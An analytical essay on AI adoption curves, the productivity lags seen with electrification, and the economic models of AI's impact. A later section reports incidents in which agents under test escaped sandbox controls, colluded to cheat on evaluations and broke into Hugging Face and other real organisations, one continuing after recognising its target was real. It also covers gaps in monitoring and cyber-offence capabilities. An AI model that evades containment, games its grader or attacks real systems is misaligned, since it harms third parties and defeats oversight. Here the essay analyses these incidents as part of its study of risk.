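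Measures of depth are much lower. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57% of firms that use AI use it in three or fewer of the fifteen business functions the survey listed. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, found that 69% of firms used AI but that the executives themselves averaged an hour and a half of use a week. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports that for about 40% of job tasks, at least one in five of the workers who perform the task use AI for it. At least half do so for less than 3% of tasks, according to the St. Louis Fed summary of the same title (2026).

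Surveys of small businesses may already show the number of AI users levelling off while users do more with it. Among graduates of a Goldman Sachs training programme, the share using AI went from 56% in 2024 to 77% in 2025 and 86% in 2026, so the yearly gain fell from 21 points to 9. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that the share of users who employed AI for financial analysis and planning rose from 18% to 42% over the same two years. If each user also gave AI 50% more work in 2026 than in 2025, total use would have risen by two-thirds while the number of users grew by only 12%. These owners had signed up for business training, so the figures are weak evidence about the average small business. PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* (2026), which covers a broader sample of small firms, also found a gap between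 trying AI and using it regularly, with 88% having tried it and 44% using it frequently.

Revenue seems to have grown faster than the number of users. OpenAI's annualised revenue more than tripled, from about $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025, while ChatGPT's weekly users a little more than doubled between February 2025 and February 2026. Part of the revenue comes from companies that build OpenAI's models into their own products, so it can't all be attributed to ChatGPT's users. Firms pay for much of this use by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes. Agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, use far more tokens than a chatbot answering a question.

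Household data, by contrast, suggest that total use of generative AI at work grew because there were more users, while the typical user used it about as much as before. Between November 2024 and November 2025 the share of American workers who used it at work every day grew by 32%, and the share who used it at work at all grew by 31%. Daily users made up 29% of users in both years. The time that workers report saving grew at a similar pace, from 1.6% of all work hours in early 2025 to 2.2% a year later, according to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (2026). The later figure is about 50 minutes in a 40-hour week, averaged over users and non-users.

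Both sets of figures can be true if a small number of people and firms account for most of the growth in spending. Allen raises the possibility that tokens used in a few areas, such as software engineering, could justify current investment in AI. A household survey would barely show this concentration, because it would count a programmer whose agents run all night as one user.

### What sets the ceiling

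In February 2026 an essay by Citrini Research, written as a memo from June 2028, circulated widely among investors. In its scenario, as Fortune (2026) summarised it, AI displaced office workers so fast that American unemployment reached 10.2%. Citadel Securities (2026), a large trading firm, responded with a note by its strategist Frank Flight. He objected that such a collapse depends on how fast AI spreads, and that technologies have historically spread along an S-curve. Adoption accelerates as costs fall, then slows because reorganising firms is expensive, regulation arrives, and the remaining adopters gain less.

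Flight's main evidence was the daily use of AI at work. He argued that this number should be turning upward if mass displacement were close, and he found it "unexpectedly stable". "Stable" is too strong, because daily use had grown by about a third in a year. A rise of three percentage points looks flat on a chart of all adults, but growth of a third a year from a small base is what one would expect early in an S-curve. His claim that there was no sudden upturn is better supported, since daily use grew no faster than occasional use.

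His more original argument is that replacing office work on a large scale would take far more computing power than the world now devotes to AI, and that the extra demand would raise the price of computing. Once a task costs more to run on a machine than to give to a person, firms will keep the person. Flight concludes that "recursive capability does not imply recursive adoption", meaning that even if an AI could improve itself, its adoption would have to wait for chips, power stations and permits.

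How much this limit matters depends on the task. If an hour of someone's work costs $40 and an AI system can do it with $5 of computation, the price of computation would have to rise more than eightfold before the person was cheaper. Light use is still far from the limit. Among the Goldman Sachs graduates who use AI, 73% pay nothing or less than $100 a month, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026). For long, difficult tasks, the limit may be closer. Flight (2026) claims in *The Economics of Intelligence* that the computation required grows with the square of a task's complexity, so a task twice as complex would need four times as much. If he is right, scarce computing power would restrict how much work firms hand over to AI well before it restricted how many firms use it.

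The obvious objection is that better models and lower prices raise the ceiling. If a new model halves the computation needed for a task, the task becomes cheaper unless the price of computation doubles, and AI may now be worth the money for firms where it wasn't last year. A more reliable model has the same effect by raising the benefit. Flight treats the limits as physical and institutional facts but never estimates where they lie, so his S-curve is compatible with almost any path over the next few years. Since his note appeared, the Census figure has risen from about 18% to 24.6%, which fits both his argument and the objection to it.

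Physical work is one of the other limits on his list that are visible in the data. In the spring of 2026, about 40% of firms in the information sector used AI, compared with 14% in retail, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Within health care, Kent Applied found that nursing and residential homes used it at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient services. Better language models won't do physical tasks such as lifting patients out of bed, though homes can still use them for paperwork.

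The effect of regulation is harder to detect. Finance and health care are among the most heavily regulated parts of the economy, yet firms in both use AI more than the average firm does. Rules haven't stopped these firms from starting to use AI, though they may still keep it out of loan decisions and diagnoses.

Trust and permission also seem to affect adoption, and managers partly control this ceiling. FedScoop's *Federal AI adoption metrics miss the human factor* reports that after the State Department put its own chatbot on an employee homepage, one employee still asked whether using it was allowed. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that differences in adoption within and between Europe and the United States were closely linked to how firms manage their staff and whether they encourage AI use. The link doesn't prove that encouragement causes adoption, since firms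 with more to gain from AI have more reason to encourage it. But if even part of the link is causal, a firm can raise its own adoption ceiling without a better model.

### How well the standard curve fits

AI adoption resembles the lower half of an S-curve. The share of American firms using AI was small for a while after ChatGPT appeared and then rose faster. Large firms and rich countries adopted it first, as they did with many earlier technologies. Word of mouth alone probably does not explain how quickly household use grew. In the Bass model's terms, external influence probably mattered more than usual, because a free product with worldwide press coverage was available to almost everyone at once.

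The Census data don't show the upper half of the S-curve. It appears only in surveys where most respondents have already tried AI, so growth has to slow because few people are left to try it. These surveys are poor evidence about the ceiling for serious use, and household and revenue figures conflict on whether serious use per person is growing at all. The assumption that the product stays the same as it spreads also fails for AI.

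For the next six months, firms' own plans are a better guide than any of the three curves. In the winter of 2025–26, 22% of American firms expected to be using AI within half a year, and surveys between May and July 2026 found that 21% to 22% were using it. The logistic curve is usable for perhaps a year beyond that, during which the choice of ceiling makes little difference. Nobody has a comparable basis for forecasting the total amount of work people will hand to AI, which no official survey yet measures.

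## From adoption to productivity and social change

A firm that buys a new machine may get little from it until people change how they work. Economists use the term "complementary investment" for the training, reorganisation and equipment that a new technology needs before it brings much benefit. The need for this investment is the usual explanation for why impact lags behind adoption, and the standard example is the electrification of American factories.

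### How factories went electric

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, answered that an observer in 1900 could have said the same of electricity. Thomas Edison had begun selling electric power in 1882, but by the turn of the century, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* (Faster, Please!), only 3% of American homes had electric light, and electric motors made up less than 5% of the capacity driving factory machines.

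*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the system that electric motors replaced. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long steel shafts under the ceiling of every floor, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines. The shafts turned all day even if only a few machines were in use. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, and a broken shaft could stop a whole room.

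From 1883 some owners replaced the engine with a motor and kept everything else. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts. In the 1890s factories began to adopt "group drive", in which each cluster of machines had its own motor and a short shaft. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%, but fuel was at most about 3% of production costs, so the saving was less than 1% of those costs.

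The large gains came with "unit drive", which gave each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the production steps. Buildings could be lighter and single-storey because the roof no longer carried shafts, and cranes could travel overhead where the belts had been. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker reported that electric driving often raised output by 20 to 30% with the same floor space, machinery and workforce.

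Engineers therefore knew about the gains two decades before most factories had them. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, attribute the delay largely to old plants that still worked and were not profitable to scrap. Utility power also remained expensive until about 1914 to 1917. David adds that architects and electrical engineers had to learn, one site at a time, how to build the new factories. In the 1920s, cheap power and an investment boom made it worthwhile to build new plants around unit drive.

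The table combines motor capacities from Atack and Bateman's *Power in manufacturing-horsepower of equipment* with Devine's figures for total drive capacity and productivity in American manufacturing.

| Year | Electric motors' share of drive capacity (%) | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 5 | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25 | 167 | 59 |
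| 1919 | 53 | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78 | 322 | 75 |

Electric motors' share of factory drive capacity rose most between 1909 and 1919, but productivity jumped in the following decade. Output per hour rose by about 1.2% a year from 1899 to 1919 and by 5.6% a year from 1919 to 1929. Output per unit of capital fell until 1919, partly because factories that added motors often kept the old shafts and belts. Motors already supplied more than half of drive capacity in 1919, but an economist who judged electricity by that year's productivity figures would have concluded that it did little.

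Electricity was not the only cause of the surge. David tied about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity to the growth in motor capacity. David and Wright also point to the end of mass immigration from Europe, after which industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired, and workers changed jobs less often. Productivity growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups, so the gains were too widespread to come from a few lucky inventions.

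### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) modelled this kind of history in *The Productivity J-Curve*. When a firm adopts a general-purpose technology, it spends money and working time on new procedures, training and software. These investments pay off later, but official statistics record few of them as output. Measured productivity therefore falls at first, or grows more slowly than true productivity. Later the hidden investments help to produce goods that the statistics do record, and measured productivity grows faster than true productivity. Plotted over time, the measurement error dips and then rises, like a letter J.

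Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit of goods a year. For two years it moves ten of them from production to redesigning the work around AI. In the third year they return to production, and the new procedures raise output by 8%.

| Year | Workers making goods | Workers on the redesign | Measured productivity | Productivity with the redesign counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
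| 1 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 108 | 103 |

The statistics show a 10% slump followed by a 20% boom. The last column counts the redesign as output while the ten workers produce it and as an input, like a machine, from year 3. Producing it required forgoing 20 units of goods. If the firm needs 25% of that each year to cover depreciation and a normal return, 5 of the 8 extra units only cover the investment, and the firm is about 3% more efficient.

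Brynjolfsson and his co-authors used share prices to estimate investments that balance sheets don't record. If a dollar of computers raises a firm's market value by much more than a dollar, they attribute the excess to training, procedures and other hidden assets that came with the computers, and to the cost of installing them. After adjusting for such assets, they put American productivity 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above at the end of 2017. The correction adds about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth between those dates. Most of the correction comes from software, and the effect of AI was still small.

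The method relies on share prices, which can also reflect market power or a bubble. Anyone who applied it to AI companies in 2026 would have to decide how much of their value came from either. It is also easy to invoke the J-curve for a technology that will never raise productivity, because productivity growth would be weak at first whether or not gains came later. A better test is whether the firms and industries that invested most go on to pull ahead in productivity, as heavily electrified industries did in the 1920s.

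### The stages of "AI as Normal Technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor apply this history to AI. They divide the path to impact into inventing methods, such as large language models, developing products that use them, early adoption, and adaptation. In Narayanan's slides, the product is an AI code editor, early adoption is individuals using it to build simple apps, and adaptation would be extremely personalised software. Each stage has its own speed limit, and they expect the whole process to take decades, as it did for electricity and computers.

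"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that progress will be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis, made by the medical software company Epic, seemed accurate in testing but missed two-thirds of cases in use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are often the treatment for the condition it was supposed to predict. Self-driving cars improve by driving, collecting data and using it to drive better, much as the program AlphaZero learned chess by playing itself. AlphaZero needed only hours, but the cars have needed more than two decades because nobody could put thousands of unready cars on the road to learn from their crashes.

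Narayanan and Kapoor also compiled about 50 uses of statistical prediction in decisions about people, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still rely on decades-old methods, and Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this largely to safety concerns. This evidence is weaker than the sepsis case, since agencies may have kept the old methods because the new ones were little better. In a 2020 study that Narayanan co-authored, 160 research teams tried to predict how children's lives would turn out, and the best machine-learning models barely beat a simple formula.

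For work that isn't dangerous, the two authors stress unwritten knowledge. A company's staff know which customers need a phone call and which rules they can bend, and an AI system may have to learn this separately in each organisation. They also argue that exams are a poor guide to usefulness. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% on the bar exam, but lawyers spend much of their time on work that is harder to test, such as preparing filings that competent colleagues would disagree about. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, makes a similar point about the time horizon, because the tasks used to measure it are self-contained and easy to check, whereas office tasks depend on other people and changing goals.

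Their later reply, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, argues that AI often speeds up steps that were not holding anyone back. Earlier software had already made those steps easy, and the remaining bottlenecks are often legal or institutional. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks are obvious. In law, both sides may use AI to produce more documents, with no gain to society. The reply also reports that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users used them on a given day.

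That last example also counts against the thesis. Use of the thinking models rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. This change to the product removed much of the apparent barrier posed by the habits of hundreds of millions of people, without requiring them to learn anything. Developers can't redesign a hospital or a court in the same way, so the thesis is stronger for institutions than for individual users.

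### Ding on national power

A footnote in the same essay acknowledges the influence of Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who applied the distinction between invention and diffusion to competition among states. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding argues that the advantage goes to the country that spreads a general-purpose technology most widely through its economy, and not, as is commonly believed, to the one that dominates the newest industries. He thinks this spread depends more on training many ordinary engineers than on having a few brilliant inventors.

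His cases include the United States and Germany before the First World War. Germany led in chemistry and in much of the science behind the new industries, but American firms spread machine tools and interchangeable parts across manufacturing, helped by a broad supply of mechanical engineers. In the late twentieth century, Japan overtook the United States in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected it to become the leading economy. But American businesses adopted computers more widely than Japanese ones did, and the United States kept its lead.

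If Ding is right, having the best AI model in a given month gives a country less of an advantage than news reports imply. David and Wright compared electrification in the United States, Britain and Japan and found that institutions for improving workers' skills mattered, which gives his theory some support. But his evidence comes from only a few industrial revolutions, and other things changed during each of them. Japan's slump, for example, also followed the collapse of a property bubble. His theory concerns power that grows out of a productive economy, so it would be a poor guide if a few AI systems directly gave a state a decisive military or intelligence advantage.

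There has hardly been time to test the theory on AI. A far larger share of people use AI in the United Arab Emirates than in the United States, but Ding's argument is about use throughout production, which a count of users does not measure.

### When AI does the whole job

The comparison with electricity assumes that people must rebuild their work around the machine. But an AI system that could do a whole office job might fit into the way work is already organised. It could read the same emails, use the same programs and take the same instructions from a manager as the employee it replaced. The firm would have to reorganise about as much as it does when it hires someone.

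Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024), where he called such a system a "drop-in remote worker". He expected firms to integrate weaker AI slowly because doing so takes a lot of tedious work. Drop-in workers might therefore arrive before firms had made full use of the weaker systems, and the economic value of AI would then jump.

AI might also do some of the complementary work itself. A coding agent can connect two databases, and a language model can turn old case files into a training manual, whereas an electric motor could not redesign a factory. OpenAI now sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to help them adopt its products. If AI could do most of that work, its adoption would not be limited, as electricity's was, by a shortage of people who knew how to install it. Licensing requirements and managers'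 reluctance to give up staff would be harder for AI to overcome.

New firms can bypass the department head. A start-up with ten people and many AI agents has no old procedures to unlearn. Offsetting Behaviour's *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026), a response to the Citadel Securities note, refers to this mechanism in its title. The term comes from the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who described how new firms with better methods drive out established ones.

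Electrification suggests that this route works but can take a long time. The best electric factories were new ones, but old plants survived for decades, and one Maine shoe factory still used shafts in 1962. A software start-up can grow much faster than a factory owner can build. But David warned that a firm's information systems don't wear out as buildings do, so an established firm may never have to replace them. Start-ups also have to win customers' trust, and in banking or medicine they need permission to operate. The opposing case is therefore strongest for work done entirely on computers for customers who can easily switch suppliers.

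### Acemoglu and GATE

Economists who put numbers on the effect of AI disagree by much more than the usual margin. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu of MIT multiplied a few shares together. About 20% of work tasks, weighted by their value, are exposed to AI, and firms could profitably automate about 23% of those within ten years, which makes 4.6% of all tasks. Early experiments suggested an average cost saving of about 14% on such tasks. The product is

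0.199 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

or a gain in total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital combined, of about 0.66% over the whole decade.

In GATE, a model that Epoch AI released in 2025, investment buys computing power, which lets AI perform a larger share of tasks. The extra output then funds more computing power. AI's share of tasks can eventually reach 100%, and economic growth along the way becomes far faster than any on record.

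The main difference between the two models is that GATE assumes AI will come to do every task, while Acemoglu's assumes it will do only a small, fixed share. Raising that share in Acemoglu's formula is not enough to produce GATE's results. If AI cut costs by 14% on half of all tasks, productivity would rise by about 7% in ten years, which would be a large gain but not a revolutionary one.

Full automation would affect growth differently from partial automation because human labor would no longer be the scarce input. Suppose production needs every task in fixed proportions and AI does nine-tenths of them at almost no cost. If all workers move to the remaining tenth, output can rise at most tenfold, and growth slows as output nears that ceiling. If AI does the last tenth too, the ceiling disappears because machines can produce more machines. Suppose each dollar of machinery then yields 50 cents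 of output a year, society reinvests 40% of that output, and 10% of the machinery wears out each year. The stock of machinery grows by 20% minus 10%, or 10% a year. Output grows at the same rate for as long as energy and materials allow, compared with the world economy's usual growth of about 3% a year.

Both numbers are model projections, not measurements. Acemoglu took his estimated cost savings from experiments with the AI systems of 2022 and 2023, and the share of tasks that firms could profitably automate from a study of computer vision. GATE cannot be checked against history because full automation has never occurred.

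Survey data already suggest that the lower estimate may be too low. American workers reported in early 2026 that generative AI saved them 2.2% of all work hours. If they had used all of that time for equally valuable work, and labour accounts for about 60% of production costs, output would be 1.3% higher, twice Acemoglu's figure for the whole decade. But the workers estimated the savings themselves, and they may have spent some of the saved time on breaks.

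### The evidence of 2026

Software is the best place to look for an early impact, because programmers adopted AI sooner than most workers and leave detailed records. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang reported in 2026 that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but releases of finished software by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match.

A calculation shows how both figures can be right. Suppose that writing code takes 36% of the time from idea to release, and that AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, as a 180% rise in activity would imply if activity measured speed. The total time falls from 100 units to 64 + 36/2.8, or about 77, so the same team can release 30% more software. Even if writing code took no time, the team could release only 56% more until it also sped up design, testing and approval. Narayanan and Kapoor describe this bottleneck, and their prediction has done well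 here. The prediction would stop holding if AI took over the other steps, as the opposing camp expects.

Some of the extra code may also create work later. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), by Hao He and colleagues, compared open-source projects before and after they adopted the AI code editor Cursor with similar projects that did not adopt it. Adopters produced much more code at first, but the increase was temporary, while their code remained more complex and set off more automated warnings. The study covers the tools of 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may write cleaner code. Its results are a reason not to measure output in lines of code, and not to assume that a dip in measured productivity always reflects an investment in later gains.

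The employment studies disagree about young workers. Erik Brynjolfsson, who co-wrote the J-curve paper, worked with Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen on records from ADP, a large American payroll company. In August 2026 they reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, compared with 13% in their first version a year earlier. They found no widespread displacement of workers overall. They mainly compare workers in more and less exposed jobs within the same firm, so a bad year for the firm as a whole can't explain the gap.

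For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in Denmark in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT appeared, they could rule out average effects larger than 1% on pay or hours, even though many employers encouraged its use.

The studies measure different things. The Danish study follows people who mostly had jobs already, and their pay does not change when a firm stops hiring graduates. It also ended before coding agents became common. The American study captures hiring, but it measures how exposed a job is to AI rather than whether the employer uses it. Software companies hired too many people during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose in 2022, which would also have hurt beginners in exposed jobs. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues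 still found the gap when they excluded technology firms, so those cuts are probably not the whole explanation.

A fall in entry-level hiring with little change elsewhere is consistent with both camps' views. Firms usually adjust to a new technology by not replacing people who leave, which affects beginners first. The replacement of whole jobs might also begin this way, since junior staff do the most clearly defined work. Aschenbrenner's argument implies that the losses will spread to experienced workers in the same occupations as AI takes over entire jobs, but the payroll data do not show that so far.

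## Effects that do not wait for wide adoption

Old factories and untrained architects delayed the gains from electricity because many firms had to reorganize their work first. The argument that slow adoption delays a technology's impact applies to effects like these, which grow with the number of users. A hospital that hasn't adopted AI gets no productivity gains from it, but an outsider can still use AI to break into the hospital's computers.

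Narayanan and Kapoor accept this limit in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a reply to Thompson published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They write that they expect effects on jobs to be slow because diffusion is slow. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, since an attacker can skip the slow process of organisational adoption.

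### Who has to use the technology

| Who has to use the AI | Examples of effects | What decides the timing |
|---|---|---|
| Millions of people or firms | Higher productivity, lost jobs | Adoption and reorganisation |
| One capable user | A cyberattack, a biological weapon | When a capable model reaches someone willing to misuse it, and how well the targets are protected |
| Only the developer | Faster research inside the company, an agent acting outside its instructions | What the company builds and how well it contains it |

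A small calculation shows why one capable user can matter so early. Suppose a country has 100 million adults, and each AI user has a one-in-a-million chance of carrying out a serious attack with it in a given year. With N users, the chance of at least one attack that year is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^N

This is about 10% when 0.1% of adults use AI, 63% when 1% do, and 99% when 5% do. If productivity gains are proportional to the number of users, the country would have only a twentieth of the gain from full adoption when 5% of adults use AI. The example also assumes that attackers adopt the technology no faster than anyone else. If they seek it out, the first attack comes sooner.

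The expected number of attacks still grows with adoption, from one a year at 1% to a hundred at 100%. Adoption therefore remains a useful guide to fraud and other crimes whose harm comes from the number of attacks, but a poor one when a single attack could be catastrophic.

### Nuclear weapons, worms and gene drives

From 1949 to 1952 only the United States and the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons, yet every major power already had to plan around them. Nine countries have them today, fewer than 5% of the members of the United Nations. A table of national adoption rates like those of Comin and Hobijn would show this low adoption but not the weapons' effect on countries without them.

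Nuclear power came from the same physics as nuclear weapons, but the electricity it supplies depends on how many plants countries build. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that nuclear power, unlike nuclear weapons, had no arms race, because the harm from an unsafe plant falls mainly on the country that runs it. They consider nuclear power the right comparison for accidents with civilian AI. They exclude military AI from their analysis, so their thesis doesn't cover the uses of AI that most resemble nuclear weapons.

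Enriched uranium is hard to make, which has helped keep the number of nuclear states small. Narayanan and Kapoor see no equivalent physical bottleneck for AI, and they expect rivals, especially states, to match the best systems within months. A dangerous AI capability might therefore begin with one or two owners, as the bomb did, but spread much faster.

Some technologies spread without anyone choosing to adopt them. In January 2003, infections by a computer worm called Slammer followed an S-curve, doubling every 8.5 seconds at first and reaching about 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Biologists have built something similar with gene drives, which are edited genes that pass to nearly all of an animal's offspring instead of the usual half. In a 2018 experiment at Imperial College London, a gene drive spread through caged mosquito populations until they collapsed within 7 to 11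 generations.

### Agents that left their test environments

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit flaws in software. The models got past the controls separating them from the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a research model that the company had never intended to release. Because that model had no customers, a survey of AI adoption could not have counted it.

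The agents, which were copies of the models working on separate test problems, were looking for answers. Greenblatt (2026), an AI safety researcher who investigated the incident, reports that about 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat and that 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI found that 93% of the problems discussed on the board came from a set of 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Many agents already had the answer they needed but kept going because they wrongly believed the grading software would also check how they had found it.

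Most of the public evidence comes from OpenAI. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) provide an outside check in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, based on a total of six days at the company. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, with exceptions noted in the report.

The breach led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations in six of those runs, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. One model recognised that its target was real and continued anyway. Another, an unreleased research model, stopped once it worked this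 out. Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training. That is plausible for the model that stopped, but less so for the model that continued after recognising that its target was real.

The problem also occurs outside developers' own tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates new models, disclosed in its *Incident Report* that agents it was testing had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off some safety filters. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents involving agents from major developers. That count includes agents that only faked their results, and it can't be converted into a rate because the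 total number of runs is unknown.

Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that an AI system would have to prove reliable in minor tasks long before anyone gave it access to consequential ones. In July, the agents gained unauthorized access during the kind of testing meant to establish that reliability. OpenAI responded much as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict, by stopping the tests and redesigning its controls, but only after the break-in.

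The incidents are weaker evidence about the products that customers use, because OpenAI ran the tests without the safeguards it applies to released models. It later found that its standard ChatGPT set-up could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. A company's internal use of a model can therefore be much riskier than public use. Internal use may also speed up the company's research, another effect that does not require customers.

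### From the developer to anyone

An attacker who doesn't work for an AI company has to wait for access to a capable model. AISI tests models by having them attack simulated company networks. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed one 32-step attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second simulation, which no earlier model had done, in 3 of 10 attempts. On a separate set of narrower tasks, Mythos Preview exceeded AISI's earlier trend. But the simulated networks were small and undefended, and each attack started from inside the network, so AISI drew no conclusion about well-defended systems. The Hugging Face breach is one later case in which agents got into a real company from outside.

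Companies can monitor customers who use their models and ban those who misuse them, but they lose that control with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the leading open-weight models matched the cyber performance of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, down from a gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The open models were also cheaper. A long simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed comparison models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

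Comin and Hobijn measured adoption lags in decades because they studied how long whole countries took to adopt a technology. A single attacker needs only to download a model once, so the relevant lag is the delay before open-weight models match closed ones, which AISI estimates at a few months. It based this on a small number of models, however, and warns that the estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight developers will repeat the latest advances in closed models.

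### Skill and materials

Access to a model doesn't guarantee a successful attack, especially in biology. Narayanan and Kapoor note that a biological attack also requires materials, specialised equipment and practical know-how. AISI reports that the best models have far surpassed PhD-level experts on biology questions, but says knowledge alone falls far short of the help an experienced researcher gives in the laboratory.

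In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Participants spent up to eight weeks, without human guidance, on tasks that included growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

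The trial can't rule out a substantial benefit from AI. The researchers had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people finished that the study had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

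The trial ran from June to August 2025 and used models that are now old. It began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and added GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in the last weeks. Safety filters can't explain the weak results, because the researchers used versions without them. But the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. They warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case. The trial is good evidence that the chatbots of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent virologists in eight weeks. It provides little evidence about the models of late 2026, and none about what AI can do for someone who already has the training.

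### The adoption of defences

Defenders can use the same AI as attackers. Narayanan and Kapoor compare it to earlier programs that search software for flaws at a scale no person could match. Those programs, which were free to download, became standard tools of defence, partly because a company has deeper access to its own systems than an intruder does. In *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, AISI describes using the newest models to look for weaknesses in its own computers.

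But a defence protects only those who adopt it. Six months before the Slammer worm appeared, Microsoft published a fix for the flaw it exploited, yet tens of thousands of machines still lacked the fix when the worm struck. Claude broke into its targets with basic techniques such as guessing weak passwords, and the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed. Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue that institutions adopt new technology slowly, name schools, hospitals and power grids as under-defended. If they are right about slow adoption, these institutions will also be slow to adopt defences, while attackers can use new technology without waiting for a committee's approval.

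Some defences avoid this delay because one organisation can install them on everyone's behalf. In one of the Anthropic incidents, Claude uploaded malicious software to a public library of computer code. The library's automatic checks removed it after about an hour, after it had run on 15 systems. Browser and phone updates work similarly. Defenders can therefore keep up more easily where a few companies maintain software for millions of users than where each hospital runs its own.

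Detection is also uneven. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. One team noticed unauthorised internet access in late May, but the company did not connect its agents to the breach until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach, but it improved that monitoring with knowledge of the incident, so a new kind of attack might be harder to catch.

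So far the recorded damage has been small. OpenAI says its agents took limited private data from Hugging Face, and the most serious of Anthropic's incidents exposed a database with several hundred rows. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own report, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But the agents could have done more harm, because they had gained administrator-level control of several groups of Hugging Face's servers. The damage stayed small largely because they were looking for test answers, and a criminal with the same access could have had a different aim.

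### Adoption curves as forecasts of risk

An adoption curve, with delays added for reorganisation, is a reasonable starting point for forecasting job losses and productivity. It also gives some guidance on fraud and on how many firms run AI agents that an attacker could try to hijack.

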